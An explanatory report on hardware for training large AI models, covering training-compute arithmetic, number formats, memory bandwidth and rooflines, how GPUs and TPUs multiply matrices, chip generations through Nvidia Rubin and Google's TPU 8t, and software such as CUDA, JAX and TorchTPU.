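# Hardware for training large AI models: GPUs, TPUs, memory limits and the supply of chips

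## What a training chip has to do

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, chips built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), designed mainly by the American company Nvidia, or tensor processing units (TPUs), designed by Google. GPUs were first made for drawing images, while Google created the TPU for neural networks. One chip is far too slow and has far too little memory to train a leading model, so developers run thousands together for weeks or months. Chips can also run well below their rated speed. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Scale Your Model*, an online book from Google DeepMind, that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily end up doing only a tenth of that if it spends its time moving numbers in and out of memory.

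A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Predictions improve fairly steadily as developers add parameters, text and computation together, which is why training runs have become so big. The largest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

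### One training step

Training repeats a single cycle. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers for every token into a new list. The chips then compare the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were.

The backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse. The chips use the chain rule of calculus to work out each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This calculation needs the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the chips have to keep them in memory until then. An optimiser (a rule such as Adam, which also keeps running averages of past gradients) then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins.

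Gradients from a handful of sentences are noisy, so developers average them over a great deal of text before each update to the model. The global batch is all the text used for one update, usually counted in tokens. The microbatch is the part that one copy of the model processes in a single forward and backward pass. An example in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* has 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens spread over 128 GPUs. The global batch is therefore about 2 million tokens, and each GPU handles four sequences, or 16,384 tokens. If each GPU holds a full copy of the model but has room for only one sequence at a time, it can run four microbatches in turn and add up the gradients, which gives the same update apart from rounding.

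### Counting the arithmetic

The main operation in a layer is a matrix multiplication. It multiplies a batch of B tokens, each represented by D numbers, by a weight matrix with D rows and F columns. The output has B × F entries, and each entry takes about D multiplications and D additions, so the whole multiplication takes about 2 × B × D × F floating-point operations. This report uses FLOP for a number of these operations and FLOP/s for the number per second. The matrix contains D × F weights, so the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token.

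The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size. One gives the gradient of the weights, and the other gives the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. That adds 4 FLOP per weight per token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* goes through the standard language-model design, the Transformer, layer by layer and arrives at the same total:

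training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The other operations in a layer, such as normalising the numbers or passing them through a simple non-linear function, take a few FLOP per number, whereas each entry in the output of a matrix multiplication takes thousands, because D is in the thousands for a large model. Matrix multiplication therefore accounts for nearly all the arithmetic, though not always for nearly all the running time, as the memory calculations below show.

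For Llama 3, the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. One of the rule's known gaps is in attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each token with the others in its sequence. The rule omits the attention work that grows with the square of the sequence length. *How To Scale Your Model* puts this omitted work at T/(8D) of the rest, where T is the sequence length, assuming the usual proportions between layer sizes. For D = 8,192, the omitted work is an eighth of the rest at 8,192 tokens and equals it only at around 64,000 tokens.

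The rule also assumes a dense model, which uses every weight to process every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and send each token through only a few. For these models, only the parameters active for a given token count.

Training a dense model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 GPU, which became the usual reference for this kind of estimate, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Sixteen thousand H100s running at 40% of peak deliver a combined 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would finish in about a million seconds, or 11.5 days. One H100 at the same efficiency would need about 500 years.

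The 40% in that calculation is the model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the rate at which the hardware does the arithmetic the model strictly requires, divided by the hardware's peak rate. Extra work does not count, so recalculating activations that were discarded to save memory keeps the chips busier without raising the MFU.

MFU describes how efficiently the chips work while training is under way, while goodput is the share of total time in which the run makes real progress. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* excludes time lost to hardware faults, network stalls and recoveries from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state) from goodput. If the 11.5-day run had a goodput of 90%, it would take 12.8 days. Google is aiming for more than 97% with its newest training chip, the TPU 8t, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs* by Vahdat, the company's chief technologist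 for AI infrastructure. That figure is a design target, not a measurement.

### Number formats

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. FP32, the traditional format, uses 32 bits, or four bytes. Eight of those bits set the size of the number (the exponent) and 23 hold its digits. BF16 uses two bytes. It keeps the eight exponent bits but drops most of the digit bits, so it covers the same range with much less precision. FP8 uses one byte and FP4 half a byte.

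In Nvidia's layout, a four-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Nvidia's NVFP4 format groups the numbers in blocks of 16 and stores a scale factor for each block, so that every block can use the full range of these values.

Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory, and a chip designer can fit more multipliers for them into the same area. But a chip gains speed from a format only if it has circuits for that format. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the documentation for Google's seventh-generation TPU, lists 2,307 TFLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8. For the previous generation, Trillium, it lists 918 TFLOP/s in both. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs multiply in FP4 at four or six times the BF16 rate, depending on the GPU model.

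Training still works with numbers as coarse as FP8, which is now widely used. For FP4, the best public evidence is Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which compares FP4 and FP8 versions of a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The FP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The FP4 model did a little worse at coding, averaging 56.67 against 59.52, which the researchers suspect is noise in the evaluation.

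That is encouraging, but Nvidia sells the hardware that makes FP4 fast, and 12 billion parameters is small next to a leading model. "Training in FP4" is also a loose description. The run diverged when the researchers put every linear layer (the plain matrix multiplications) into FP4, so they left 16% of those layers in BF16. Attention also stayed in higher precision, and the master copy of the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages stayed in FP32. The saving therefore applies to most of the multiplications but much less to what the chip has to store.

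### Speed, bandwidth and capacity

Most of these numbers are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Nvidia lists the H100 with 80 GB of HBM and a transfer rate of 3.35 terabytes per second. The processor's on-chip memory is much faster but far smaller. The largest cache on an H100 holds 50 MB, according to Baseten's *3.1 GPU Architecture*. Google's chips also have far more HBM than on-chip memory. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists the TPU 8t with 216 GB of HBM and 128 MB of on-chip memory for its matrix unit. A large model's weights don't fit in on-chip memory, so the processor loads each layer's weights from HBM, piece by piece, every time it computes that layer.

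A chip can therefore run short of three things, which people often confuse. Arithmetic speed is how many operations the chip performs per second. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second travel between HBM and the processor. Memory capacity is how many bytes HBM can hold. Engineers who call a program "memory-bound" nearly always mean that it lacks bandwidth rather than capacity.

Too little speed or bandwidth makes a training run take longer, but too little memory capacity makes it crash or prevents it from starting. Even without gradients, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in BF16 occupy 140 GB, which is more than one H100 can hold.

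### The roofline

Whether speed or bandwidth sets the pace of an operation follows from two divisions:

time for arithmetic = FLOP required / peak FLOP/s

time for data = bytes moved / bandwidth

A chip can usually fetch the next piece of data while it works on the current one. The operation then takes about as long as the slower of the two steps, fetching or computing. With no overlap, it takes the sum of the two times, which is at most twice as long.

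An operation's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it requires per byte of data moved. A chip's ridge point is its peak FLOP/s divided by its bandwidth. Arithmetic takes longer than data movement when the operation's arithmetic intensity exceeds the chip's ridge point. Plotted against arithmetic intensity, the chip's highest possible speed rises in a straight line (bandwidth × intensity) up to the ridge point, then stays flat at the peak. This roof-like shape gives the roofline model its name.

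For an H100 in BF16, the ridge point is 989 trillion FLOP/s divided by 3.35 trillion bytes/s, or about 295 FLOP per byte. Many operations fall far short of that. A chip that multiplies two long lists of BF16 numbers entry by entry and sums the results performs two operations for every four bytes it reads, an intensity of 0.5 FLOP per byte. Memory bandwidth would limit an H100 to under 2 TFLOP/s on that task.

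Matrix multiplication is the great exception. With two bytes per number, the chip reads 2BD bytes of activations and 2DF bytes of weights and writes 2BF bytes of results, so

arithmetic intensity = 2BDF / (2BD + 2DF + 2BF) = BDF / (BD + DF + BF)

When the weight matrix is large compared with the number of tokens, DF is much larger than the other two terms in the denominator, and the expression simplifies to approximately B. This is because the chip fetches each two-byte weight once and uses it for B tokens, with two operations per token. A larger batch therefore means more operations per byte fetched.

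An H100 thus needs about 295 tokens at a time to reach full speed on such a multiplication. Google's Ironwood, at 2,307 TFLOP/s and 7.38 TB/s, needs about 313. An H100 can reach at most a third of its peak with 100 tokens, and about 0.3% with a single token, as when a model writes an answer for one user.

The approximation puts the threshold too low for small matrices. By the exact formula, the H100's threshold is about 318 tokens for a weight matrix 8,192 numbers on a side and roughly 700 for one 1,024 on a side. The two multiplications in the backward pass involve matrices of the same shapes, so their threshold is about the same, or higher if the chip writes the gradients in FP32.

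Narrower formats barely change the threshold as long as speed doubles whenever the bytes per number halve. On Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, speed has grown faster than that. The table shows the results of the same two divisions using the makers' published figures, with weights and arithmetic assumed to use the same format.

| Chip and format | Peak without sparsity (TFLOP/s) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) | Tokens needed |
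|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
| Ironwood, BF16 | 2,307 | 7.38 | 313 | 313 |
| Ironwood, FP8 | 4,614 | 7.38 | 625 | 313 |
| TPU 8t, FP4 | 12,600 | 6.53 | 1,930 | 483 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 208 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 | 456 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,823 | 456 |

A single training sequence of 4,096 tokens exceeds each of these thresholds several times over, so arithmetic speed, not memory bandwidth, normally limits the big multiplications in a dense model. Bandwidth still limits normalisation and similar steps, which have a low arithmetic intensity however large the batch is. It can also limit mixture-of-experts models. With 64 experts, two of which handle each token, an average expert receives one token in 32, so the batch needed to reach the H100's threshold rises from 295 tokens to about 9,400.

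Memory capacity also matters here, because the activations for the tokens in a microbatch have to fit in HBM alongside everything else. A chip with ample bandwidth but too little capacity may be unable to hold a batch large enough to keep it busy.

### What a peak figure leaves out

These calculations depend on using the right peak speed, and chipmakers advertise several. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16 for the H100, but Nvidia explains in a footnote that this assumes sparsity and that the ordinary figure, used above, is half as high. Sparsity here means that two of every four weights are zero, in a pattern the chip can skip. Ordinary training uses full matrices, so it gains nothing from sparsity.

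The spread is even wider for Rubin. Nvidia rates one Rubin GPU at 50,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity, 35,000 in FP4 without it, 17,500 in FP8 and 4,000 in BF16. A buyer who trains in BF16 therefore gets less than a tenth of the highest figure. Other specifications can change before a product reaches customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the same GPU, but Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2 TB/s.

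Comparing computing speeds across number formats can be badly misleading. When Google launched Ironwood in 2025, it claimed that a full 9,216-chip system had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's top-ranked supercomputer, according to insideHPC's *Google Launches 'Ironwood' 7th Gen TPU* (2025). Google was comparing 42.5 exaflops (42.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) with 1.7 exaflops, but Ironwood's figure was in FP8 and El Capitan's was in FP64, which uses eight bytes per number. DatacenterDynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* notes that a machine with a given number of petaflops in FP64 is more powerful than one with the same number in FP8.

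Chips seldom reach even the correct peak. How To Scale Your Model estimates that H100s usually get to 80–85% of it and TPUs to about 95%, though the estimate comes from people who were working at Google at the time. A whole training run gets a lower percentage because it also includes low-intensity steps and communication between chips.

MFU depends on which peak is used. An H100 that sustains 400 TFLOP/s of useful work has an MFU of 40% against its BF16 peak without sparsity, 20% against the BF16 figure on Nvidia's product page, and 10% against the FP8 figure on the same page.

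## How a GPU and a TPU each multiply matrices

In a large model, multiplying 4,096 tokens, each represented by 8,192 numbers, by a weight matrix of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns takes 5.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or a little over half a millisecond on an H100 at its peak. In BF16 the activations occupy 67 MB and the weights 134 MB, together more than either a GPU or a TPU can hold in its on-chip memory. Both kinds of chip therefore cut the matrices into rectangular tiles, bring a few tiles at a time close to the arithmetic circuits, and use each one as often as possible before fetching the next. GPUs and TPUs differ in how many processors share this work, and in whether it is arranged by the hardware during the run or beforehand by a compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions).

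### The GPU: many small cores

An H100 has 132 cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has 148. Each H100 core contains 128 of what Nvidia calls "CUDA cores", which are single arithmetic circuits.

A GPU program, or kernel, describes the work of one thread, and the GPU runs many thousands of threads at once. The hardware handles them in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction on different data. Several warps form a block. All the threads in a block run on the same core and share its on-chip memory.

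For the multiplication above, a typical kernel assigns each block a tile of the result that is 128 tokens high and 256 columns wide. There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 tiles, and the hardware gives each core a new one when it finishes the last. The 132 cores need eight rounds, but only 100 of them have work in the eighth, which wastes about 3% of the chip's capacity.

To compute its tile, a core works along the 8,192 numbers that the rows of one matrix share with the columns of the other, 64 at a time:

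1. A copying circuit brings a 128 × 64 slice of the activations and a 64 × 256 slice of the weights into the core's own memory. In BF16 the two slices take up 48 KB.
2. The core's four matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, multiply the slices. Each unit does 512 multiply-adds per clock cycle, so this takes about 1,000 cycles.
3. The matrix units add the products to running totals in the core's registers, the storage nearest the arithmetic circuits.

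After 128 rounds the totals are complete and the core writes the tile to HBM.

A fetch from HBM takes hundreds of cycles, so a core that waited for each one would be idle most of the time. To prevent this, each core has four schedulers. On every cycle, a scheduler picks a warp whose data has arrived and issues that warp's next instruction. Waiting warps keep their registers, so switching between them takes no extra time, and an H100 core can hold up to 64 warps at once. Matrix kernels use fewer warps because the running totals fill so many registers. They rely more on fetching data early. The core's memory has room for four pairs of slices, and some warps only request the next slices.

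Multiplying each pair of slices takes about 4.2 million FLOP, or 85 FLOP per byte, so at full speed the 132 cores would take in 11.6 TB/s, more than three times what the H100's HBM can deliver. The chip's cache lets it keep up, because cores working on neighbouring tiles need many of the same slices. The first request for a slice brings it into the 50 MB cache that all the cores share, and later requests read it from there. An H100 can also send one slice to several cores at once.

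### The TPU: two large cores

Google's training chips do the same job with two cores. Google chose two for TPU v2, its first training chip, and has kept that number since, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective by four Google engineers. Some of its inference chips have only one. Google calls each TPU core a "TensorCore", which is a complete processor, unlike Nvidia's Tensor Core, a single multiplying circuit inside a processor.

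A TPU core contains one or more large matrix units, a vector unit for everything that isn't a matrix multiplication, and a block of fast on-chip memory called VMEM. A small scalar unit controls these parts by reading very long instructions (322 bits each in TPU v2). Each instruction has separate slots for different parts of the core, so a single one can feed the matrix unit and add two vectors in the same cycle. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a design in which one scalar unit directs four matrix units and 2,048 vector arithmetic circuits. By comparison, an H100 GPU has 528 schedulers.

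A TPU has no spare warps to switch to when data is late, so Google's compiler, XLA, works out in advance which tile to copy, where in VMEM to put it and when to start. VMEM holds only what the program has copied there, unlike a cache, which fills automatically according to recent use. A copying engine moves the data and sets a flag when it finishes, and the program can wait for that flag.

In the example, a TPU with 128 × 128 matrix units would go through these steps:

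1. The copying engine brings chunks of the activations and weights from HBM into VMEM.
2. The core loads one 128 × 128 block of weights into a matrix unit. The whole weight matrix contains 4,096 such blocks.
3. Activations stream through the matrix unit in pieces of eight tokens by 128 numbers. Each piece takes eight cycles, and the block of weights stays in place for as many tokens as the compiler has lined up.
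4. The core adds the partial results from different blocks, and the copying engine returns the finished chunks to HBM.

All four steps run at once on different chunks, so the matrix unit rarely waits. How To Scale Your Model puts VMEM's bandwidth at about 22 times that of HBM. A multiplication whose data is already in VMEM therefore needs an arithmetic intensity of only 10 to 20 FLOP per byte to run at full speed, compared with a few hundred when the data comes from HBM. The compiler can sometimes load the next layer's weights into VMEM during attention, which needs other data. VMEM is usually too small for this unless engineers have split the layer across several chips.

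### A systolic array, step by step

The TPU's matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of cells that each multiply, add and pass their numbers to a neighbouring cell on every clock cycle. In a small example, two tokens, A = (1, 2, 3) and B = (4, 5, 6), form a 2 × 3 matrix of activations, and the weights form a 3 × 3 matrix with rows (1, 2, 1), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 3).

The array has nine cells, each holding the weight from the same position in the matrix. A token's three activations enter from the left, the first into the top row, the second into the middle row one step later, and the third into the bottom row one step after that. At every step, each cell multiplies the activation arriving from its left by its weight and adds the total arriving from above. It then passes the activation to the right and the new total down. Because the activations are staggered, each one reaches a cell at the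 same step as the total to which its product is added.

| Step | Left column (weights 1, 3, 2) | Middle column (2, 1, 1) | Right column (1, 2, 3) | Results leaving the array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1×1 = 1 | | | |
| 2 | A: 1 + 2×3 = 7; B: 4×1 = 4 | A: 1×2 = 2 | | |
| 3 | A: 7 + 3×2 = 13; B: 4 + 5×3 = 19 | A: 2 + 2×1 = 4; B: 4×2 = 8 | A: 1×1 = 1 | A: 13 |
| 4 | B: 19 + 6×2 = 31 | A: 4 + 3×1 = 7; B: 8 + 5×1 = 13 | A: 1 + 2×2 = 5; B: 4×1 = 4 | A: 7; B: 31 |
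| 5 | | B: 13 + 6×1 = 19 | A: 5 + 3×3 = 14; B: 4 + 5×2 = 14 | A: 14; B: 19 |
| 6 | | | B: 14 + 6×3 = 32 | B: 32 |

The result is (13, 7, 14) for token A and (31, 19, 32) for token B, after 18 multiply-adds. The chip read nine weights and six activations from on-chip memory and wrote six results, for a total of 21 transfers. A simple processor would need 72 transfers if it fetched two factors and a running total for every multiply-add, then stored the new total.

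The saving grows with the size of the array. In a 256 × 256 array, each activation takes part in 256 multiplications after a single read, and the chip stores none of the intermediate totals. This avoids traffic between on-chip memory and the arithmetic circuits that would otherwise take a lot of wiring and energy. Traffic to HBM depends on the size of the tiles and the number of tokens, as it does on a GPU, so the roofline still applies to a systolic array.

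The nine cells in the example could have done 54 multiply-adds in six steps but did only 18, because the array takes time to fill and empty. With 1,000 tokens instead of two, the same array would need 1,004 steps and its cells would be busy 99.6% of the time. A real TPU also loads the next block of weights while using the current one, so the filling delay occurs only at the start.

### When the matrix is smaller than the array

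Even with a long stream of tokens, a weight matrix smaller than the array wastes part of it. A 64 × 64 matrix occupies a quarter of the cells in a 128 × 128 array and a sixteenth of those in a 256 × 256 array, and the remaining cells multiply zeros. A matrix slightly larger than the array also wastes cells. A 300 × 300 matrix needs four passes through a 256 × 256 array and uses 34% of the cells across them.

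The early TPUs built for training had 128 × 128 arrays, and Google moved to 256 × 256 with Trillium and Ironwood. The bigger array does four times as much work per cycle, but only when the matrices are large enough to fill it, which means at least 256 in each dimension. The main layers of a large model fill it easily, with dimensions such as 8,192, which is a multiple of 256.

Attention is harder to fit to a TPU's array. It splits each token's numbers into groups called heads, and many models use heads of 64 numbers. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that current TPUs are most efficient with heads of 128 or 256, and recommends changing the model to match. With heads of 64, attention's multiplications fill at most a quarter of a 256 × 256 array. The H100's matrix instruction handles 64 rows at a time, with a depth of 16, so a head of 64 fits without loss. A model designed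 on GPUs can therefore run correctly on a TPU but leave much of its capacity unused.

### From TPU v1 to the 8t and 8i

The first TPU, which Google announced in May 2016, only ran models that had already been trained. It had a 256 × 256 array for 8-bit integers and ordinary memory chips, whose low bandwidth limited its performance. TPU v2 followed in 2017 with the two cores, BF16 arithmetic and HBM, and Jouppi and colleagues say its block diagram still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood.

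Later generations mostly added more of the same parts. Between v2 and Ironwood (2025), peak BF16 speed per chip rose 50-fold, from 46 to 2,307 TFLOP/s. Jouppi and colleagues' 100-fold figure compares Ironwood in FP8 with v2 in BF16. HBM capacity and bandwidth each grew only about tenfold, from 16 to 192 GiB and from 700 to 7,300 GB/s. On-chip memory quadrupled, from 32 to 128 MiB, because memory circuits have shrunk more slowly than logic. Since peak speed grew faster than HBM bandwidth, the ridge point rose from about 66 FLOP per byte to over 300, and a multiplication that kept a v2 fully busy might leave an Ironwood waiting for data.

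The retrospective lists two 128 × 128 arrays for v2, eight for v5p and four 256 × 256 arrays for Ironwood. The Ironwood count is hard to reconcile with the chip's speed, because four such arrays would need a 4.4 GHz clock to reach 2,307 TFLOP/s in BF16. The same calculation gives a plausible 1.75 GHz for v5p. Ironwood probably has more multipliers than those four arrays contain.

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Some of its earlier chips, including the v5e and Trillium, leaned towards inference, but Google now develops training and inference chips side by side. Gupta and Mugazambi list the 8i with 288 GB of HBM, 8.6 TB/s of bandwidth and 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much on-chip memory as the 8t. The 8t is faster at arithmetic, with 12,600 TFLOP/s in FP4 against the 8i's 10,100.

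The 8i needs the extra memory and bandwidth because writing text one token at a time involves little arithmetic per byte, and the chip also has to read the stored record of each conversation. In a talk covered in ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's engineers explained that a chip built for both training and inference would have circuits that sit idle during one of the two jobs while taking up area and part of the power budget. ServeTheHome found the 8t's block diagram very similar to earlier ones, with a few changes for training. One is a better-balanced vector unit, which lets more of the normalisation and other small steps run while the matrix units are working.

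Neither chip was on general sale in November 2026. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as "coming soon", along with two newer variants: the 8tx, for confidential inference and small-scale training, and the 8i Max, with twice the 8i's compute. Ironwood was the newest TPU that customers could rent without special arrangements.

### From Volta to Rubin

Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs in 2017, with the Volta generation. Each of Volta's 640 units multiplied 4 × 4 matrices, doing 64 multiply-adds per cycle. The A100 of 2020 had fewer units, but each did 256 multiply-adds per cycle. That figure doubled to 512 in the H100 (2022) and again to 1,024 in the B200 (2024). Peak 16-bit speed rose from 125 TFLOP/s on Volta to 312 on the A100, 989 on the H100 and about 2,250 on the B200.

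Rubin, the 2026 generation, has 224 cores and 896 matrix units on two large dies, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia rates it at 4,000 TFLOP/s in BF16, or about 4.5 per matrix unit, only a little more than the B200's 3.8. Nearly all the improvement is in narrow formats such as FP8, where the speed per unit rose from about 7.6 to 19.5 TFLOP/s.

The way programmers use the matrix units has also changed. On Volta, the 32 threads of a warp held pieces of the input in their own registers and multiplied them together. On the H100, groups of 128 threads start much larger multiplications, which read their input directly from the core's shared memory, and a separate circuit copies whole tiles from HBM. On Blackwell, a single thread can start a multiplication, a dedicated 256 KB memory beside the matrix units holds the running totals, and two neighbouring cores can work on one tile. Much like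 a TPU program, a fast Blackwell kernel consists largely of planned copies of large tiles into on-chip memory, followed by a few instructions that each start a huge amount of arithmetic.

### The newest training chips compared

| Chip | Peak BF16 (TFLOP/s) | Peak FP8 (TFLOP/s) | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 GB | 8.0 | 1,000 |
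| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 GB | 19.2 | 1,800–2,300, unofficial |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 GiB | 7.4 | around 1,000, rough estimate |
| Google TPU 8t (2026) | not published | not published | 216 GB | 6.5 | not published |

All the speeds exclude sparsity. The gaps for the 8t make it hard to compare, because most training still uses BF16 and FP8, and Google gives only the chip's FP4 speed. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that nobody can assess its improvement in 8-bit and 16-bit formats without the missing speeds. Gupta and Mugazambi say that FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix units. If they mean double the FP8 rate, the 8t would reach about 6,300 TFLOP/s in FP8, roughly a third of Rubin's figure.

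The power column is the least reliable. Rubin's range comes from AgentWiki, an unofficial source. Jouppi and colleagues give Ironwood's power only relative to TPU v2. A full Ironwood system has 123 times the power rating of a full v2 system and 36 times as many chips, which works out to 3.4 times as much power per chip. Google rated the v2 chip at 280 W, which suggests about 1,000 W for Ironwood. On these numbers, Rubin is about 1.7 times as fast as Ironwood in BF16 and 3.8 times as fast in FP8, and uses perhaps twice the power.

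### General-purpose against specialised

Nvidia has devoted more and more of its chips to matrix multiplication since 2016, so the common description of the GPU as a general-purpose chip and the TPU as a specialised one is less accurate than it was then. Volta's matrix units were about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as its ordinary circuits were in FP32. That ratio rose to 15 on the H100 and 31 on Rubin, which Nvidia rates at 4,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 130 in ordinary FP32. Rubin's FP4 figure for training is 270 times its FP32 one. Speed in FP64, which many scientific simulations need, has barely changed, at 34 TFLOP/s on the H100's ordinary circuits and 33 on Rubin's.

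TPUs have adapted to new kinds of neural network better than sceptics expected. Critics warned that a chip tailored to the networks of 2016 would be obsolete by the time those networks changed, because a new chip takes two or three years to design and deploy. Simple layered networks made up 61% of Google's workload in 2016, and recurrent networks, once the standard for language, have practically vanished. Transformers reached 21% by early 2019 and 74% in 2026. Jouppi and colleagues point out that the v2 design handled these changes without being fundamentally altered.

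The TPU has a good record, but Transformers were an easy test of its design because they consist mainly of large, dense matrix multiplications, which a systolic array does best. Google also designs many of its own models and can choose layer sizes that suit its chips. Models with irregular, data-dependent computation would have been a harder test. Google did face such work in the huge lookup tables behind its recommendation systems, and it added a separate processor for it called the SparseCore, which takes up about 5% of the chip. The vector units have also become more flexible. Each lane in TPU v2 had two arithmetic circuits that could perform only some operations, while each lane in Ironwood has four that can perform all of them.

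Jouppi and colleagues favour a few large cores mainly because they are easier to program. With two cores that take in large blocks of data, software rarely has to split a job among processors and recombine the results, and the compiler can present the two cores as one. Timing is predictable, so the compiler can plan data copies precisely. Google also doesn't need old machine code to run on new chips, so it can widen the instructions whenever it adds hardware.

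Nvidia's customers don't normally have to program the H100's 132 cores themselves, because they can call fast kernels that Nvidia's engineers have already written for the standard operations. Anyone who needs an operation that isn't in the library still faces that difficulty. For example, FlashAttention is a widely used method that computes attention in on-chip memory without writing the large intermediate matrix to HBM. Its second version reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed, and getting to 75% required a redesign around the chip's new instructions for copying data and multiplying matrices.

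The same example also supports Nvidia's argument for programmability, which is that nobody knows which operations the next kind of model will need. Academic researchers invented FlashAttention in 2022 and wrote it for GPUs themselves, without waiting for a chipmaker or a compiler team. In November 2025, after reports that Meta was thinking of buying TPUs, Nvidia claimed that its GPUs were more versatile than chips designed for particular AI frameworks or functions, and that only its GPUs could run every AI model. The second claim is a boast, but the first has a basis in the hardware. A GPU's warps can take different paths through a program depending on the data. How To Scale Your Model acknowledges that the TPU's single point of control, though efficient, limits this sort of work. TPUs also have no FP64 circuits and can't draw graphics, so an owner has fewer other uses for them if demand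 for AI falls.

These extra abilities matter little for training a conventional Transformer, because that work consists mostly of operations that both chips do well. They matter more to researchers trying unusual designs and to cloud companies that rent the same chips to many kinds of customers.

### CUDA, XLA, JAX and Pallas

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is a system for writing GPU kernels in an extended form of C++, with a large collection of libraries. Few AI developers write CUDA code themselves, and most work in PyTorch, an open-source Python framework developed at Meta. When a PyTorch program reaches a matrix multiplication, the framework immediately runs one of Nvidia's kernels. This is called eager execution, and developers like it because they can stop at any line and inspect the numbers.

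Google's developers mostly use JAX, a Python library that records the operations in a function and passes the whole list to the XLA compiler, which can then improve the program as a whole. XLA's most important technique is fusion, which combines several operations so that intermediate results never leave the chip. Suppose a simple non-linear function follows the multiplication in the earlier example. As a separate kernel on an H100, the function has to read 67 MB from HBM and write 67 MB back, which takes about 40 microseconds, or 7% of the time the multiplication takes. A fused version applies the function before the result goes to HBM and avoids nearly all of that extra time.

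This approach is less flexible. XLA plans for matrices of known sizes, so it may have to recompile the program when a batch has a new sequence length. Developers often pad their data to a few fixed lengths to avoid this. When XLA's plan isn't good enough, they can write their own kernels in Pallas, a language in which the programmer chooses the tiles and the copies between HBM and VMEM.

The two approaches have moved closer together. Since 2023, PyTorch has had its own compiler, which fuses operations on GPUs. Triton, a language from OpenAI, lets GPU programmers describe work on tiles instead of single threads, and Nvidia added a tile-based model to CUDA in December 2025. JAX also runs on GPUs. Nvidia's lasting advantage comes more from the years its engineers have spent tuning PyTorch for its chips than from CUDA as a language. Reuters' *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage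 with Meta's help* reported in December 2025 that most developers couldn't get comparable performance from TPUs without significant extra engineering, because Google had tuned its chips for JAX.

### PyTorch on TPUs

Google's first attempt to close that gap was PyTorch/XLA, in 2020. It had no proper eager mode, compiled slowly, and forced developers to mark in their code which parts the compiler should handle. It also worked best when every chip ran exactly the same program, whereas PyTorch users commonly have one process do extra work, such as logging.

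Google and Meta began working on its replacement, TorchTPU, in mid-2025, and it became open source on 20 October 2026. TorchTPU runs operations eagerly, meaning as soon as they are called, and can also send a whole program to XLA. A third mode collects operations as they arrive and fuses them, which Basile and colleagues say makes programs at least 50% faster than plain eager execution. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) reports support for about 450 basic operations and successful runs of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Moving a program to a TPU should take little more than changing the word "cuda" to "tpu".

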